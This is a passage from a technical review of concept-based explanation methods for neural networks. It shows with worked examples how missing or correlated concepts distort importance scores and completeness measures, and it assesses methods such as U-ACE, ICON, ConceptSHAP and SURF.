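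*Beyond Attribution* reports a test with BERT, a language model, classifying film reviews. The explanation's fidelity fell only from 92.6% to 91.9% when a correlated concept was added to the list. But fidelity measures only how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. In the example above, adding the distractor with a correlation of 0.8 would improve the surrogate's fit while giving most of the weight to the wrong concept. A test of robustness to correlated concepts has to compare the weights with the known answer, and should do so at several levels of correlation.

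## What happens when the relevant concept is missing from the list?

A correlated distractor can take weight from a relevant concept that the analyst measures badly. Leaving the relevant concept off the list is the extreme case of measuring it badly. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), incomplete lists are typical of real annotated datasets, because annotation is expensive and it is hard to know every important concept in advance.

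Suppose a model's output equals a concept $z$, and a proxy $p$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $z$. $z$ and $p$ both have a variance of 1. With both concepts on the list, least squares gives $z$ a weight of 1 and $p$ a weight of 0. If $z$ is left off the list, $p$ gets a weight of 0.6. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it is why "mountain" got a weight of 0.6 in the holiday photographs when "snow" was missing.

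The bias follows a simple rule. Let $w_c$ be the weight of concept $c$ when $z$ is on the list, and $w_z$ the weight of $z$. Now predict $z$ from the remaining concepts by least squares and call the coefficients $\delta_c$. Removing $z$ from the list changes the other weights to

$$w_c+w_z\,\delta_c$$

Even a concept unrelated to $z$ can get a misleading weight. Suppose "road" has a correlation of 0.5 with "mountain" and none with "snow". If the list contains only "mountain" and "road", their weights are 0.8 and −0.4. The negative weight for "road" cancels the part of "mountain" that is related to roads rather than snow, but a reader would conclude that the model uses roads as evidence against a dog.

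A single proxy with a correlation of $\rho$ gets a weight of $\rho$, and the surrogate reproduces $\rho^2$ of the output's variance. At a correlation of 0.6, the surrogate misses 64% of the variance, which is a clear warning. At 0.9 it misses only 19%, which is a weaker warning, even though the proxy's weight has risen from 0.6 to 0.9 and the correct weight is zero.

### Removing a concept on purpose

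These calculations suggest a test on a network whose relevant concepts are known from interventions. The experimenter explains the network with the full list, then removes one relevant concept from the list and explains the network again with the same images, recording how much each remaining score and the surrogate's fit change. As a control, the experimenter removes a distractor instead, which should change very little.

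For ordinary least squares, the rule above predicts the result. The test is more informative for methods that use penalties, uncertainty estimates or edited images. For example, a penalty on absolute weights that subtracts 0.2 from every weight lowers the proxy's weight from 0.6 to 0.4. To bring the proxy's weight to zero, the penalty would have to subtract 0.6, which would also remove any concept that the model really uses with a weight of 0.6.

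A better penalty can't solve this problem. Suppose a second model's output is $0.6p+0.8q$, where $q$ is an unlisted concept independent of $p$. As in the model above, the output has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with $p$. If all the variables are normally distributed, the activations of $p$ and the outputs have the same joint distribution in both models. But the correct score for $p$ is 0 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, so a method that uses only these activations and outputs must be wrong about at least one of them. Changing $p$ while holding everything else fixed would distinguish the models.

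Basic TCAV would appear to pass the removal test even if its score for "mountain" were wrong, because that score doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The mountain CAV may point partly towards snow both before and after the removal, so the experimenter also has to compare the score with the measured effect.

### Two weak concepts that reproduce the output

Large weights can also appear when the remaining concepts have almost nothing to do with the missing one. Piratla and colleagues analyse a model whose output is $u\cdot x$, where $x$ is the input and $u$ is a direction of length 1. Neither of the two listed concepts measures $u$ properly. Their activations are

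$$c_1=(\beta_1u+(1-\beta_1)v)\cdot x\qquad\qquad c_2=(\beta_2u+(1-\beta_2)v)\cdot x$$

where $v$ is a second direction of length 1, perpendicular to $u$, that the model ignores. The overlaps $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are small, say 0.02 and 0.01. Each concept is then almost entirely a measurement of $v$, and its correlation with the output is at most about 0.02.

A surrogate can nevertheless reproduce the output perfectly. It needs weights that add up to 1 along $u$ and cancel along $v$:

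$$w_1=\frac{1-\beta_2}{\beta_1-\beta_2}=\frac{0.99}{0.01}=99\qquad\qquad w_2=-\frac{1-\beta_1}{\beta_1-\beta_2}=-\frac{0.98}{0.01}=-98$$

The total is $99\times0.02-98\times0.01=1$ along $u$ and $99\times0.98-98\times0.99=0$ along $v$. Piratla and colleagues print the second weight without its minus sign. With +98 instead of −98, the surrogate would return nearly three times the output plus 194 times the irrelevant part $v\cdot x$. They subtract the two terms correctly earlier in their derivation, so the missing sign is a slip and the weights are as large as they claim.

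The weights are also very fragile. If relearning the concept vectors swapped the two overlaps, the weights would become −98 and 99, and the most positive concept would become the most negative.

U-ACE is meant to prevent this by penalising concepts with uncertain activations. In the simplified version that Piratla and colleagues analyse, it adds a penalty of $\kappa(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the squared error, and $\kappa$ grows with the uncertainty of the overlaps. They conclude that the weights are approximately $b_1/(2+\kappa)$ and $b_2/(2+\kappa)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the average overlaps. For averages of 0.02 and 0.01, both weights would be at most 0.01.

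That approximation treats the two overlaps as equal, which removes the small difference responsible for the large weights. Solving the equations without this step gives the following results, if the coordinates of $x$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance:

| Penalty $\kappa$ | First weight | Second weight | Share of the output's variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | −98 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 34 | −33 | 56% |
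| 0.01 | 0.52 | −0.49 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | less than 0.1% |

At $\kappa=0.01$, the first weight is about fifty times the value from the approximate formula. The weights approach zero when the penalty is strong, as Piratla and colleagues say. But their theory doesn't establish that the penalty will be strong enough in practice, because U-ACE sets the penalty's strength by fitting the probe data.

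### A classifier for colours, explained without single colours

Piratla and colleagues tested this with a small network that sorts noisy images of a single colour into two classes. Red and green images belong to one class, blue and white images to the other. Instead of the four colours, the list contained four phrases that each combine a colour from one class with a colour from the other. These are the scores from U-ACE and from the two baselines that use CLIP:

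| Method | "red or blue" | "blue or red" | "green or blue" | "blue or green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-CBM | −75.4 | 21.9 | −1.4 | −23.1 |
| O-CBM | −1.8 | −1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| U-ACE | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two phrases mean the same thing, yet Y-CBM gives one a large negative weight and the other a large positive one. CLIP probably scores the two word orders slightly differently, and the regression uses the difference, much as in the calculation with 99 and −98. O-CBM treats the synonyms alike but wrongly separates red images from green ones. If a phrase had an activation of 1 when it applied and 0 otherwise, O-CBM's weights would give a red image a total of −3.7 and a green image +3.2, though both belong to the same class.

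The sizes of the scores can't be compared across methods. Y-CBM and O-CBM use activations on different scales. For U-ACE, Piratla and colleagues generally report the weight divided by its standard deviation, so a score of 0.1 means the weight is small relative to its uncertainty. U-ACE also sets small weights to exactly zero when this reduces accuracy only slightly. The comparison doesn't include how well each surrogate reproduced the network's output, which would have shown whether the large weights helped reproduce it.

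Piratla and colleagues argue that none of the phrases should be useful, because each covers a colour from both classes. This is true of any single phrase and of any weighted sum of ideal activations, but the phrases do determine the class when combined nonlinearly. "Red or blue" and "green or blue" both apply to a blue image, neither applies to a white one, and exactly one applies to a red or green one. The class is therefore the exclusive or of two listed concepts, and a small decision tree could reproduce the network perfectly using only the list. The experiment tests a linear explanation with unsuitable concepts, which is slightly different from testing a list that lacks the necessary information.

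### Large weights or weights near zero?

Both kinds of answer are defensible. In the two-concept case, the weights of 99 and −98 reproduce the model's output for every input, so someone could use this surrogate with confidence to predict the model's behaviour on similar data, provided the activations are precise. A proxy with a weight of 0.6 is also defensible because it is the best available guide to the output when nothing else is on the list.

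These weights are misleading as importance scores. Editing the mountains out of a photograph wouldn't change the output of a model that uses only snow, so an analyst who relied on the 0.6 weight would spend time on the wrong problem. Large weights that cancel each other are worse, because a reader who looks at only one of them would think the model is extremely sensitive to that concept. A concept attribution should describe what the output depends on, so by that standard the weights near zero are better.

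But a reader can't tell from a list of zeros that a concept is missing. The four scores from U-ACE could mean that the network doesn't use colour, that the phrases are badly chosen, or that the penalty was too strong. Such a list would also leave out the proxies that Abid and colleagues regard as hints to the missing concept.

U-ACE's uncertainty estimates help when a concept is on the list but missing from the probe dataset. In another experiment with the colour classifier, Piratla and colleagues kept all four colours on the list but left red or green images out of the probe dataset. Most methods then gave the absent colour a wrong score, which made red and green look unequally important to a network that had seen them equally often. U-ACE gave the absent colour a wide interval, and the difference between the two colours was not statistically significant. A reader can see from this interval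 that the data provide little evidence about that colour, but U-ACE gives no interval for a colour that is missing from the list.

A useful report should therefore include more than small scores for the proxies and a measure of the unexplained output. It should also mark groups of concepts whose weights nearly cancel, and show whether the weights stay about the same when the concept vectors are relearned. In the two-concept case, the fit is perfect, so you couldn't detect the problem from the fit alone.

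### Removing concepts from explanations of photographs

*Beyond Attribution* includes a removal test on a larger scale. It introduces UnCLE, a framework that explains a single prediction by editing the input. Given a photograph, UnCLE identifies the objects in it. A generative model then erases random combinations of those objects, and the classifier labels each edited version. Finally, a simple explanation, such as a linear model or a rule, relates the remaining objects to the classifier's labels.

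UnCLE has an advantage over a surrogate fitted to existing photographs because it chooses at random which objects to erase, so their presence in the edited images is no longer correlated with unlisted concepts. If the model relies on snow and the editor erases only the mountain, the output stays the same and "mountain" correctly gets a score near zero. But the editor can't erase a snow-covered mountain without also removing snow. An object detector found that 98.1% of edits to one set of photographs followed the instructions, but this check doesn't cover other changes to the picture.

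For the removal test, the researchers explained how YOLOv8, an image classifier, labels ImageNet photographs, and deleted a random percentage of the concepts from the list. They measured fidelity, the share of edited versions for which the explanation correctly predicts whether the classifier keeps its original label. With the full list, fidelity was 92.4% for UnCLE and 82.7% and 81.3% for two rival methods. The paper shows the results after deletion only as curves and reports that UnCLE was less affected than its rivals.

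Random deletion removes both relevant and irrelevant concepts, so some of the stability could come from deleting objects that the classifier ignored. More importantly, fidelity doesn't measure whether the remaining scores are correct. In the earlier example with circles and squares, one network used only the circle, and the two shapes agreed in 90% of the images. If "circle" is removed from the list, an explanation based entirely on the square still predicts 90% of the network's labels, even though the square has no effect on the network.

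The same limitation applies to the paper's test of correlated concepts on film reviews. The researchers added a single concept and don't say how strongly it correlated with the others. Fidelity dropped slightly, by about as much as it changed when a different language model wrote the edited reviews. Neither test starts from a known relevant concept, so neither can show what happens to that concept's importance when it is missing from the list.

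### Using the class labels to correct the concepts

A concept on the list can also carry information from something unlisted. If a photograph of a black bird has a green tint, an annotator may record a green back. The tint affects both the pixels and the annotation, so a network trained to predict "green back" may learn to recognise the tint. Such a common cause is called a confounder. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) proposes a way to remove its influence.

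They assume that the data arise in the following way, where $y$ is the class label, $d$ the part of the concept that depends on the class, $u$ the confounder, $c$ the recorded annotation and $x$ the photograph:

$$d=f_1(y)+\varepsilon_d\qquad c=d+h(u)\qquad x=f_2(u,d)+f_3(y)+\varepsilon_x$$

The two $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. The crucial assumption is that $u$ is independent of $y$, so that tinted photographs are equally common for every species. The label can then act as an instrumental variable, which means that it influences the concept but has no connection to the confounder. Averaging the annotation within each class gives

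$$\mathbb{E}[c\mid y]=f_1(y)+\text{constant}$$

because the average effects of the tint and the noise are the same in every class. The method replaces each annotation with its class average and trains a network to predict these averages from photographs. A second model then predicts the label from the corrected concepts, taking into account how uncertain they are. The explanation for a photograph consists of its corrected concept values minus their averages over the dataset.

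Bahadori and Heckerman first tried this on artificial data with 100 concepts. Without the correction, the bias remained no matter how many examples they used. The correction brought the estimates closer to the true concepts, but recovered them perfectly only when the label and the confounder affected the concepts in separate directions.

On the CUB bird photographs, 112 of the 312 concepts were easier to predict from the photograph than from the species. The ten with the largest difference all concerned colour, which fits the idea that lighting and background influence the annotations. However, differences within a species, such as those between males and females, would produce the same pattern without any confounder. Some individual corrections are convincing. For example, an annotator had marked one Pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, but the average for the species was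 0.12 and the corrected prediction was 0.11.

The correction raised the average correlation from 0.406 to 0.508 between concepts predicted from photographs and concepts predicted from species. This is weak evidence that the concepts became more accurate, because the method trains the network to predict the species averages. The model's first five guesses included the correct species for 49.3% of test photographs, up from 39.5%. But the new targets contain more information about the species than the annotations did, which could make the species easier to predict for reasons unrelated to confounding.

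A third test comes closer to measuring importance. Bahadori and Heckerman removed the lowest-ranked concepts, retrained the model that predicts the label and measured its accuracy, repeating this three times. Relative to its starting value, accuracy stayed higher with the corrected ranking. The corrected ranking was therefore better at identifying concepts that the label predictor could do without. But the test measured retrained models, and a concept that a retrained model can replace may still have mattered to the original one.

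The correction wouldn't help with the dog classifier. The dogs in its training photographs appear with snow, so snow is not independent of the label. If mountains appear with the snow, the class average for "mountain" is higher for dogs than for the other animals, and the method keeps "mountain" as a legitimate part of the explanation. The method can't remove a shortcut like this because it only removes influences that are unrelated to the class, and a shortcut helps a model by being related to the class.

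### Dividing up the variance of a layer

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that scoring concepts one at a time creates omitted-variable bias even when the relevant concept is on the list, because each calculation leaves out all the others. Their method, ICON, instead divides a network layer's variance among all the listed concepts and the class label, and reports the share that remains unexplained.

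ICON first finds the combination of concepts that varies most strongly together with some direction in the layer. It removes this shared part from both the concepts and the layer, then repeats the search until a new combination adds less than 1%. To divide the variance of each direction, it ranks the concepts and the label by their weight in the combination and enters them into a regression in that order. Each is credited only with the variance that those before it didn't explain, so shared variance goes to the strongest contributor. This is a convention for avoiding false alarms and can't be proven from the data.

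Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images with a pool of 100 concepts, of which only 15 influenced the image. Another 60 had no influence but were each correlated with one of the 15, at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The main signal connecting the image to the label was not on the list, so the label had to stand in for it. The researchers calculated the correct shares from the known causal graph and measured the error in each method's estimates on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Over 90 networks, ICON's median error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure was slightly better, with 0.14 against ICON's 0.15.

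ICON was also much less sensitive to proxies. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to unused concepts increased by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. Each method received only 30 of the 100 concepts, drawn at random, so a proxy's relevant partner was sometimes on the list and sometimes not. The results combine both cases, so it is hard to tell how well ICON handles a proxy whose partner is missing.

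In a second test, Rane and colleagues audited a skin-cancer classifier whose training images never included the dark frame of a microscope lens. They added the frame to the audit photographs so that its correlation with melanoma reached as much as 0.94. ICON still gave the frame less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%.

Including the label protects against false alarms, but it can hide a shortcut that is missing from the list. Suppose the dog classifier's output equals "snow", which isn't on the list and has a correlation of 0.9 with the label "dog" in the audit photographs. "Mountain" again has a correlation of 0.6 with snow, and is related to the label only through snow. ICON would assign 81% of the output's variance to the label and 2% to "mountain", and leave 17% unexplained. It would correctly dismiss "mountain", but the model would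 appear to recognise dogs when it detects snow.

The same paper includes an example with real data, a network that predicts a person's age from brain scans. Rane and colleagues explained its predictions using 30 concepts and the age itself. ICON assigned about 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and less than 1% to other leading concepts, such as the date of the scan, and left about 22% unexplained. But the network's predictions account for 75% of the variance in age, so the 77% largely reflects the network's accuracy. An accurate model would get a similar result whether it used signs of ageing or a shortcut missing from the list.

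They did check six of the listed concepts separately, including sex and household income, by selecting participants so that the concept was no longer correlated with age. The prediction error didn't change significantly for any of them, which suggests that the network doesn't depend on them as substitutes for age. This check requires a recorded value for the concept, so it can't be used for a concept that nobody thought to list.

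Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained share may come from missing concepts or from concepts that the network represents non-linearly. The colour classifier illustrates the second case. With ideal activations for "red or blue" and "green or blue", a linear decomposition without the label would explain none of the variance between the two classes, even though the two phrases together determine the class exactly.

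## Can an incomplete list be detected when the right answer is unknown?

The removal tests in the previous section require an experimenter who knows which concept is missing. An analyst with an ordinary classifier doesn't know this, but can measure how much of the model's performance the listed concepts recover. Yeh and colleagues proposed the standard measure, the completeness score:

$$\eta(C)=\frac{A_C-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

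$A_{\text{model}}$ is the model's accuracy, $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $A_C$ is the best accuracy achievable from the activations of the concepts in the set $C$. If a model classifies 90% of photographs correctly, and accuracy is 10% from guessing and 74% from the concepts, the score is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8.

To estimate $A_C$, Yeh and colleagues train a small network, called the map, with 500 hidden units. The map turns the concept activations back into a vector like the one in the model's layer, and the rest of the model classifies that vector. They designed the score for concepts that an algorithm discovers, but *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that it also works for concepts that users have labelled.

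In Yeh and colleagues' toy images, 15 labels depend on five shapes, and we can calculate how far the completeness score drops when the list omits one shape. If a network follows every rule and the activations are perfect, omitting shape 1 makes six of the labels partly unpredictable, which lowers average accuracy from 100% to 94.2% and completeness to 0.88. Omitting shape 3 instead lowers completeness to 0.68. A reader could easily take a score of 0.88 to mean that the list is nearly complete, although a fifth of the relevant concepts are missing. Scoring each label separately is more sensitive, since the score for label 10 falls to 0.5 without shape 1.

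The completeness score can also fall much further. If the output is the exclusive or of ten independent concepts, any nine of them predict it no better than chance. Yeh and colleagues give an example of this kind, where leaving out one concept lowers the score from 1 to 0. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show how many concepts are missing.

### Dividing completeness among the concepts

To get a score for each concept, Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness of the whole set with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned. They call the result ConceptSHAP. Imagine adding the $m$ concepts to an empty list one at a time, in random order. A concept's share is the average increase in completeness when it joins:

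$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big]$$

Suppose "snow" always adds 0.6 and "fur" always adds 0.2, so those are their shares. If "white ground" joins the list as an exact duplicate of "snow", whichever of the two comes first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 0.3. With two duplicates, "snow" gets 0.2, the same as "fur", and with three it gets only 0.15. A penalty on squared weights can have a similar effect. In an experiment with animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues removed near-duplicates first, which reduced 70 discovered concepts to 53.

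ConceptSHAP always gives a share of zero to a distractor that never changes completeness, and adding the distractor leaves the other shares the same. But a proxy can get a positive share even when the network ignores it. The earlier network uses only the circle, and a square appears in 90% of the images with a circle and 10% of those without. The circle alone has a completeness of 1. The square alone predicts 90% of the labels, so its completeness is 0.8. ConceptSHAP therefore gives the circle (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and the square (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

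*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula that makes the reason clear. For one yes-or-no concept $c$ and a model whose prediction $h$ is +1 or −1, the best accuracy at reproducing the prediction is

$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\big|\mathbb{E}[h\mid c=\ell]\big|\cdot P(c=\ell)$$

For the square, both conditional averages have a size of 0.8, which gives 90% without any training. The formula depends only on how often the concept and the prediction occur together, so it can't distinguish a concept the model uses from one that is merely correlated with the prediction.

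Yeh and colleagues' film-review experiment also shows that a concept can have a larger share of the completeness score than another concept but a smaller effect on the model's output. Passages typical of the second negative concept lowered the model's average score only to 0.364, a much smaller drop than the most negative concept caused. Yet the second concept had the larger share, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it may help to recognise mildly negative reviews, which the stronger concept misses. The published shares of the four discovered concepts add up to 0.90, although by Yeh and colleagues' own rule they should add up to the concepts' completeness of 0.97.

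In the toy experiment, Yeh and colleagues' method found vectors that matched the five relevant shapes well. The best-matching vector for each shape detected it with an average accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.88 for principal component analysis, 0.86 for k-means clustering and 0.74 for ACE. This result agrees with the student study. However, each method was set to find exactly five concepts, the correct number, which an analyst who suspects that a list is incomplete wouldn't know. The experiment also didn't test whether the shapes' ConceptSHAP shares were correct.

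### How wrong concepts can get a high score

The definition of completeness uses the best possible map, so completeness becomes meaningless if the map has no limits. A single random direction assigns a slightly different number to each photograph in a finite collection. A lookup table from these numbers to the labels would be perfectly accurate, so the random direction would count as complete. Testing the map on new photographs rules out the lookup table, but a trained map can still predict the label from activations that have little to do with the concepts' names.

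Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrated this with artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square. They kept an image network fixed and learned a direction for each colour, shape and texture from different sources of examples and labels. They then classified the objects into 36 classes from the concept scores, once with a trained classifier and once with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes:

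| Source of the concept directions | Correct concept predictions | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of image, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same kind of image, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Visually different images, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind of image, labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was perfect with all four sets of concept scores, so you can't tell from its accuracy that two of the sets are badly wrong. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so 85% of the concept predictions were still correct, but the correct rule got hardly more objects right than guessing (about 3%).

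Different lists can also perform almost equally well. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) had a language model write two lists of concepts for ImageNet. The lists had 4,523 and 4,380 concepts after filtering, and the resulting models were 71.95% and 71.89% accurate. But the concepts behind individual predictions, and their weights, could be quite different.

### Comparing the list with random directions

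A useful control is to replace the named concepts with the same number of random directions, then train and test the map in the same way. If the random directions score as well as the named concepts, the named concepts' high score is not evidence that they are the right ones.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that when a linear model is fitted to reproduce a linear output from $k$ random directions, its expected squared error falls linearly with $k$ and reaches zero when $k$ equals the number of dimensions $d$ of the representation. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, 12 random directions in a 512-dimensional representation therefore reproduce 12/512 = 2.3% of the output's variance on average, 256 reproduce half, and 512 reproduce all of it.

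Real representations usually need fewer, because they don't vary freely in every dimension. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if all the vectors lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, $m$ random directions are enough to reconstruct them exactly. If $m$ is 50, a list of 50 meaningless concepts can have a completeness of 1.

They ran the control on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and concepts from three common sources did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found the same trend when predicting whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Rounding the random concepts' scores to yes or no always made the predictions worse, but even the rounded scores became more informative as their number grew. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), penalizing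 the classifier more strongly for the number of concepts it used generally lowered its accuracy with 60 random concepts.

A correct list of concepts can score no higher than random directions, because with enough directions both reach a completeness of 1. The score is more informative for short lists, or with a map that can use only a few concepts per prediction. The analyst should repeat the control with many random sets and report how much higher the named concepts score. A completeness of 0.90 is impressive if random sets reach 0.30, but not if they reach 0.88.

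*CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, reports that a list of only four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) has a completeness above 0.9 in every language model tested. The list may be nearly complete, but four random directions might score almost as well if the models' representations mostly reflect how positive a review is overall.

### The choice of surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that a complicated map from concepts to predictions can hide a bad explanation. A reader sees the concepts and their importance scores, but not the trained network that turns them into a prediction. Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called SURF (surrogate faithfulness), which needs no training. It multiplies each concept activation by its stated importance and adds up the results for each class.

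They tested the measures on an image network with 101 classes, whose final layer gives each class a weight vector. The perfect explanation used the direction of this vector as the class's only concept and its length as the importance. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. These are the percentages of photographs for which each surrogate chose the same class as the network, averaged over ten runs:

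| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's trained map | ICE's reconstruction | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importance scores | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random scores and directions | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

ICE is another method for discovering concepts. Its surrogate reconstructs the layer's vector from the concepts and ignores their importance scores, so it can't detect that those scores are random. The trained map did far better with random directions than with perfect ones. With perfect directions, some map reproduces the network exactly as long as the 101 class vectors are linearly independent, so the 9.0% probably reflects failed training. With random directions, the map found the right class, but its class scores were off by 168 on average.

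The percentages for SURF also hide a large error in its class probabilities. With random importance scores, it still chose the right class for 97.5% of the photographs, but the error in its probabilities was 0.86. Kumar and Ahuja measure this error as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1. They therefore recommend comparing all class scores and probabilities, not just the top class.

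Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class. ICE reproduced the network's top class for 98.9% of photographs, but with a probability error of 0.63. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.20. On VGG11, an older network, the autoencoder's error rose to 0.57.

SURF tests the explanation as a reader sees it, which is slightly different from testing whether the list is complete. A complete list fails if its importance scores are poor, or if its concepts determine the class only in combination, like "red or blue" and "green or blue" in the colour classifier. SURF also works only for a network's final layer. To test the list itself, the analyst still has to fit a map, which should be simple and compared with random directions.

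### Three kinds of error

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, separate the errors that a single completeness score mixes together. Their framework starts from a decoder, which turns concept activations back into the model's representation. Passing the decoded representation through the rest of the model gives a rebuilt model. There are then three outputs to compare: the original model's, the rebuilt model's, and the sum of the concept attributions plus a constant. The errors are root-mean-square differences between them:

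- **Fidelity error** is the difference between the original and the rebuilt model.
- **Additivity error** is the difference between the rebuilt model and the sum of the attributions.
- **Attribution error** is the difference between the original model and the sum of the attributions. It is at most the fidelity error plus the additivity error.

For example, if the original output for a photograph is 5, the rebuilt model returns 4, and the attributions add up to 4.5, these errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The sum of the attributions is closer to the original output than the rebuilt model's output is only because two errors partly cancel.

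If the decoder and the rest of the model are both affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), each concept contributes its activation times a fixed weight. We get the same contribution whether we add the concept to an empty input, remove it from the full one, or multiply its activation by the output's gradient. The additivity error is therefore zero, and the attribution error equals the fidelity error.

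An exclusive or shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the rebuilt model computes $v_1+v_2-2v_1v_2$, which is 0 when both concepts are present. Adding either concept to an empty input raises the output by 1, so each gets 1 and the total is 2. Removing either one from the full input raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets −1 and the total is −2. The attributions would be wrong even if the rebuilt model were a perfect copy of the original, with a fidelity error of zero.

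Kůr and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, using 5, 25 and 50 discovered concepts. With the four affine decoders, the additivity error was practically zero, as predicted. With a nonlinear decoder and 50 concepts at the last layer, it was 2.40 when they added concepts and 4.46 when they removed them. They also tried newly fitted versions of the rebuilt model's final stage, which reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so most of that error seems to come from information missing from the concepts, at least for this network.

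Kůr and colleagues compare the rebuilt model's outputs with the original model's, not with the true labels as Yeh and colleagues do, so a map can't score better by correcting the model's mistakes. But their results concern only how well the numbers match. If a list has "mountain" in place of "snow", an affine decoder still gives an additivity error of zero, because the attributions correctly describe the rebuilt model. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation.

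### When a residual shows what is missing

Some methods add an unnamed component for everything that the named concepts leave out. MCD (multi-dimensional concept discovery) represents each concept by several directions and collects all remaining directions of the representation in a residual. The concepts and the residual together reconstruct the representation exactly, so the fidelity error would be zero even if every named concept were irrelevant. Kumar and Ahuja therefore removed the residual before they scored MCD. It still reproduced 99.4% of the top classes, but with a probability error of 0.43.

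The size of the residual can be informative if it refers to the output. Twelve directions in a 512-dimensional representation leave about 98% of its variance in the residual if all dimensions vary equally, even when the model uses only those twelve. Kůr and colleagues found that the parts their decoders failed to reconstruct lay mostly in directions to which the final layer was insensitive. For a linear final layer with weights $w$ and a representation $h$, the analyst can instead split the output:

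$$w^{\top}h=w^{\top}Ph+w^{\top}(h-Ph)$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of $h$ that lies in the directions of the named concepts, and the last term is the residual's contribution.

Suppose a model uses only snow and the list contains only "mountain". Their directions are perpendicular, but the two concepts have a correlation of 0.6 in the photographs. The split correctly assigns the whole output to the residual, whereas a regression on the mountain activations would leave only 64% of the variance unexplained, as in the previous section. The split loses this advantage if the mountain vector points partly towards snow, because it then counts some of the snow as mountain.

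A residual trained together with the concepts is harder to interpret, because it can learn information the concepts already contain. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes networks with a second path around the concepts. On artificial images whose concepts carried no information about the label, these networks were no less accurate than an ordinary network. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show whether they use the concepts, and a large contribution from the second path doesn't show that the list is incomplete. Fitting the named concepts first, and then fitting the residual only to what they leave unexplained, reduces this problem.

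### Interpreting the result

**A low completeness score** shows that this map couldn't recover the model's performance from these activations. Before concluding that the list is incomplete, the analyst should give the same map the full representation, which should yield a score near 1. This check is needed because training can fail. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023), ten concepts recovered more of a language model's accuracy than five, but training failed completely with 50 and 100. If the map passes the check, the remaining explanations are poor concept vectors and missing concepts. *GCExplainer* (2021), a method for networks that classify parts of graphs, provides a plausible example of missing concepts. On one artificial dataset, completeness was only 0.68 although the network was 99% accurate. Most of the discovered concepts described the background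 graph, which accounts for two of the eight classes.

A high score justifies using the concept activations to predict the model's output on similar data. If the score is well above those of random directions, the named directions also carry more of the relevant information than arbitrary ones. A high score doesn't show that the model uses any particular concept, because showing that requires an intervention.

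A large residual in the output shows that the model depends on something outside the directions of the named concepts, but not what that something is. The analyst can look at the photographs in which the residual contributes most, guess a concept, and add it to the list. The guess gains support if adding the concept shrinks the residual much more than adding a random direction does.

A list that lacks a concept can still have a small residual or a high score if it includes a proxy that always appears with that concept. Changing the probe data helps reveal the omission. In the example with circles and squares, a list containing only the square has a completeness of 0.8 on the original images but 0 on images where the two shapes are independent. A list with the circle scores 1 on both sets. An analyst who can't generate such images can at least select photographs in which the suspected concepts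 don't appear together and recalculate the score.

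## What happens when a model is trained to predict through a faulty list of concepts?

A faulty list can distort a post-hoc explanation without changing the model being explained. In a CBM, the list is part of the model, so a fault in the list changes what the model learns. If the list for the dog classifier lacks "snow", the CBM may become less accurate, or it may learn to pass information about snow through the score of another concept, such as "mountain".

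In joint training, a CBM's concept detectors and its label predictor, which computes the label from the concept scores, learn together by minimising

$$\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\mathcal L_{\text{label}}$$

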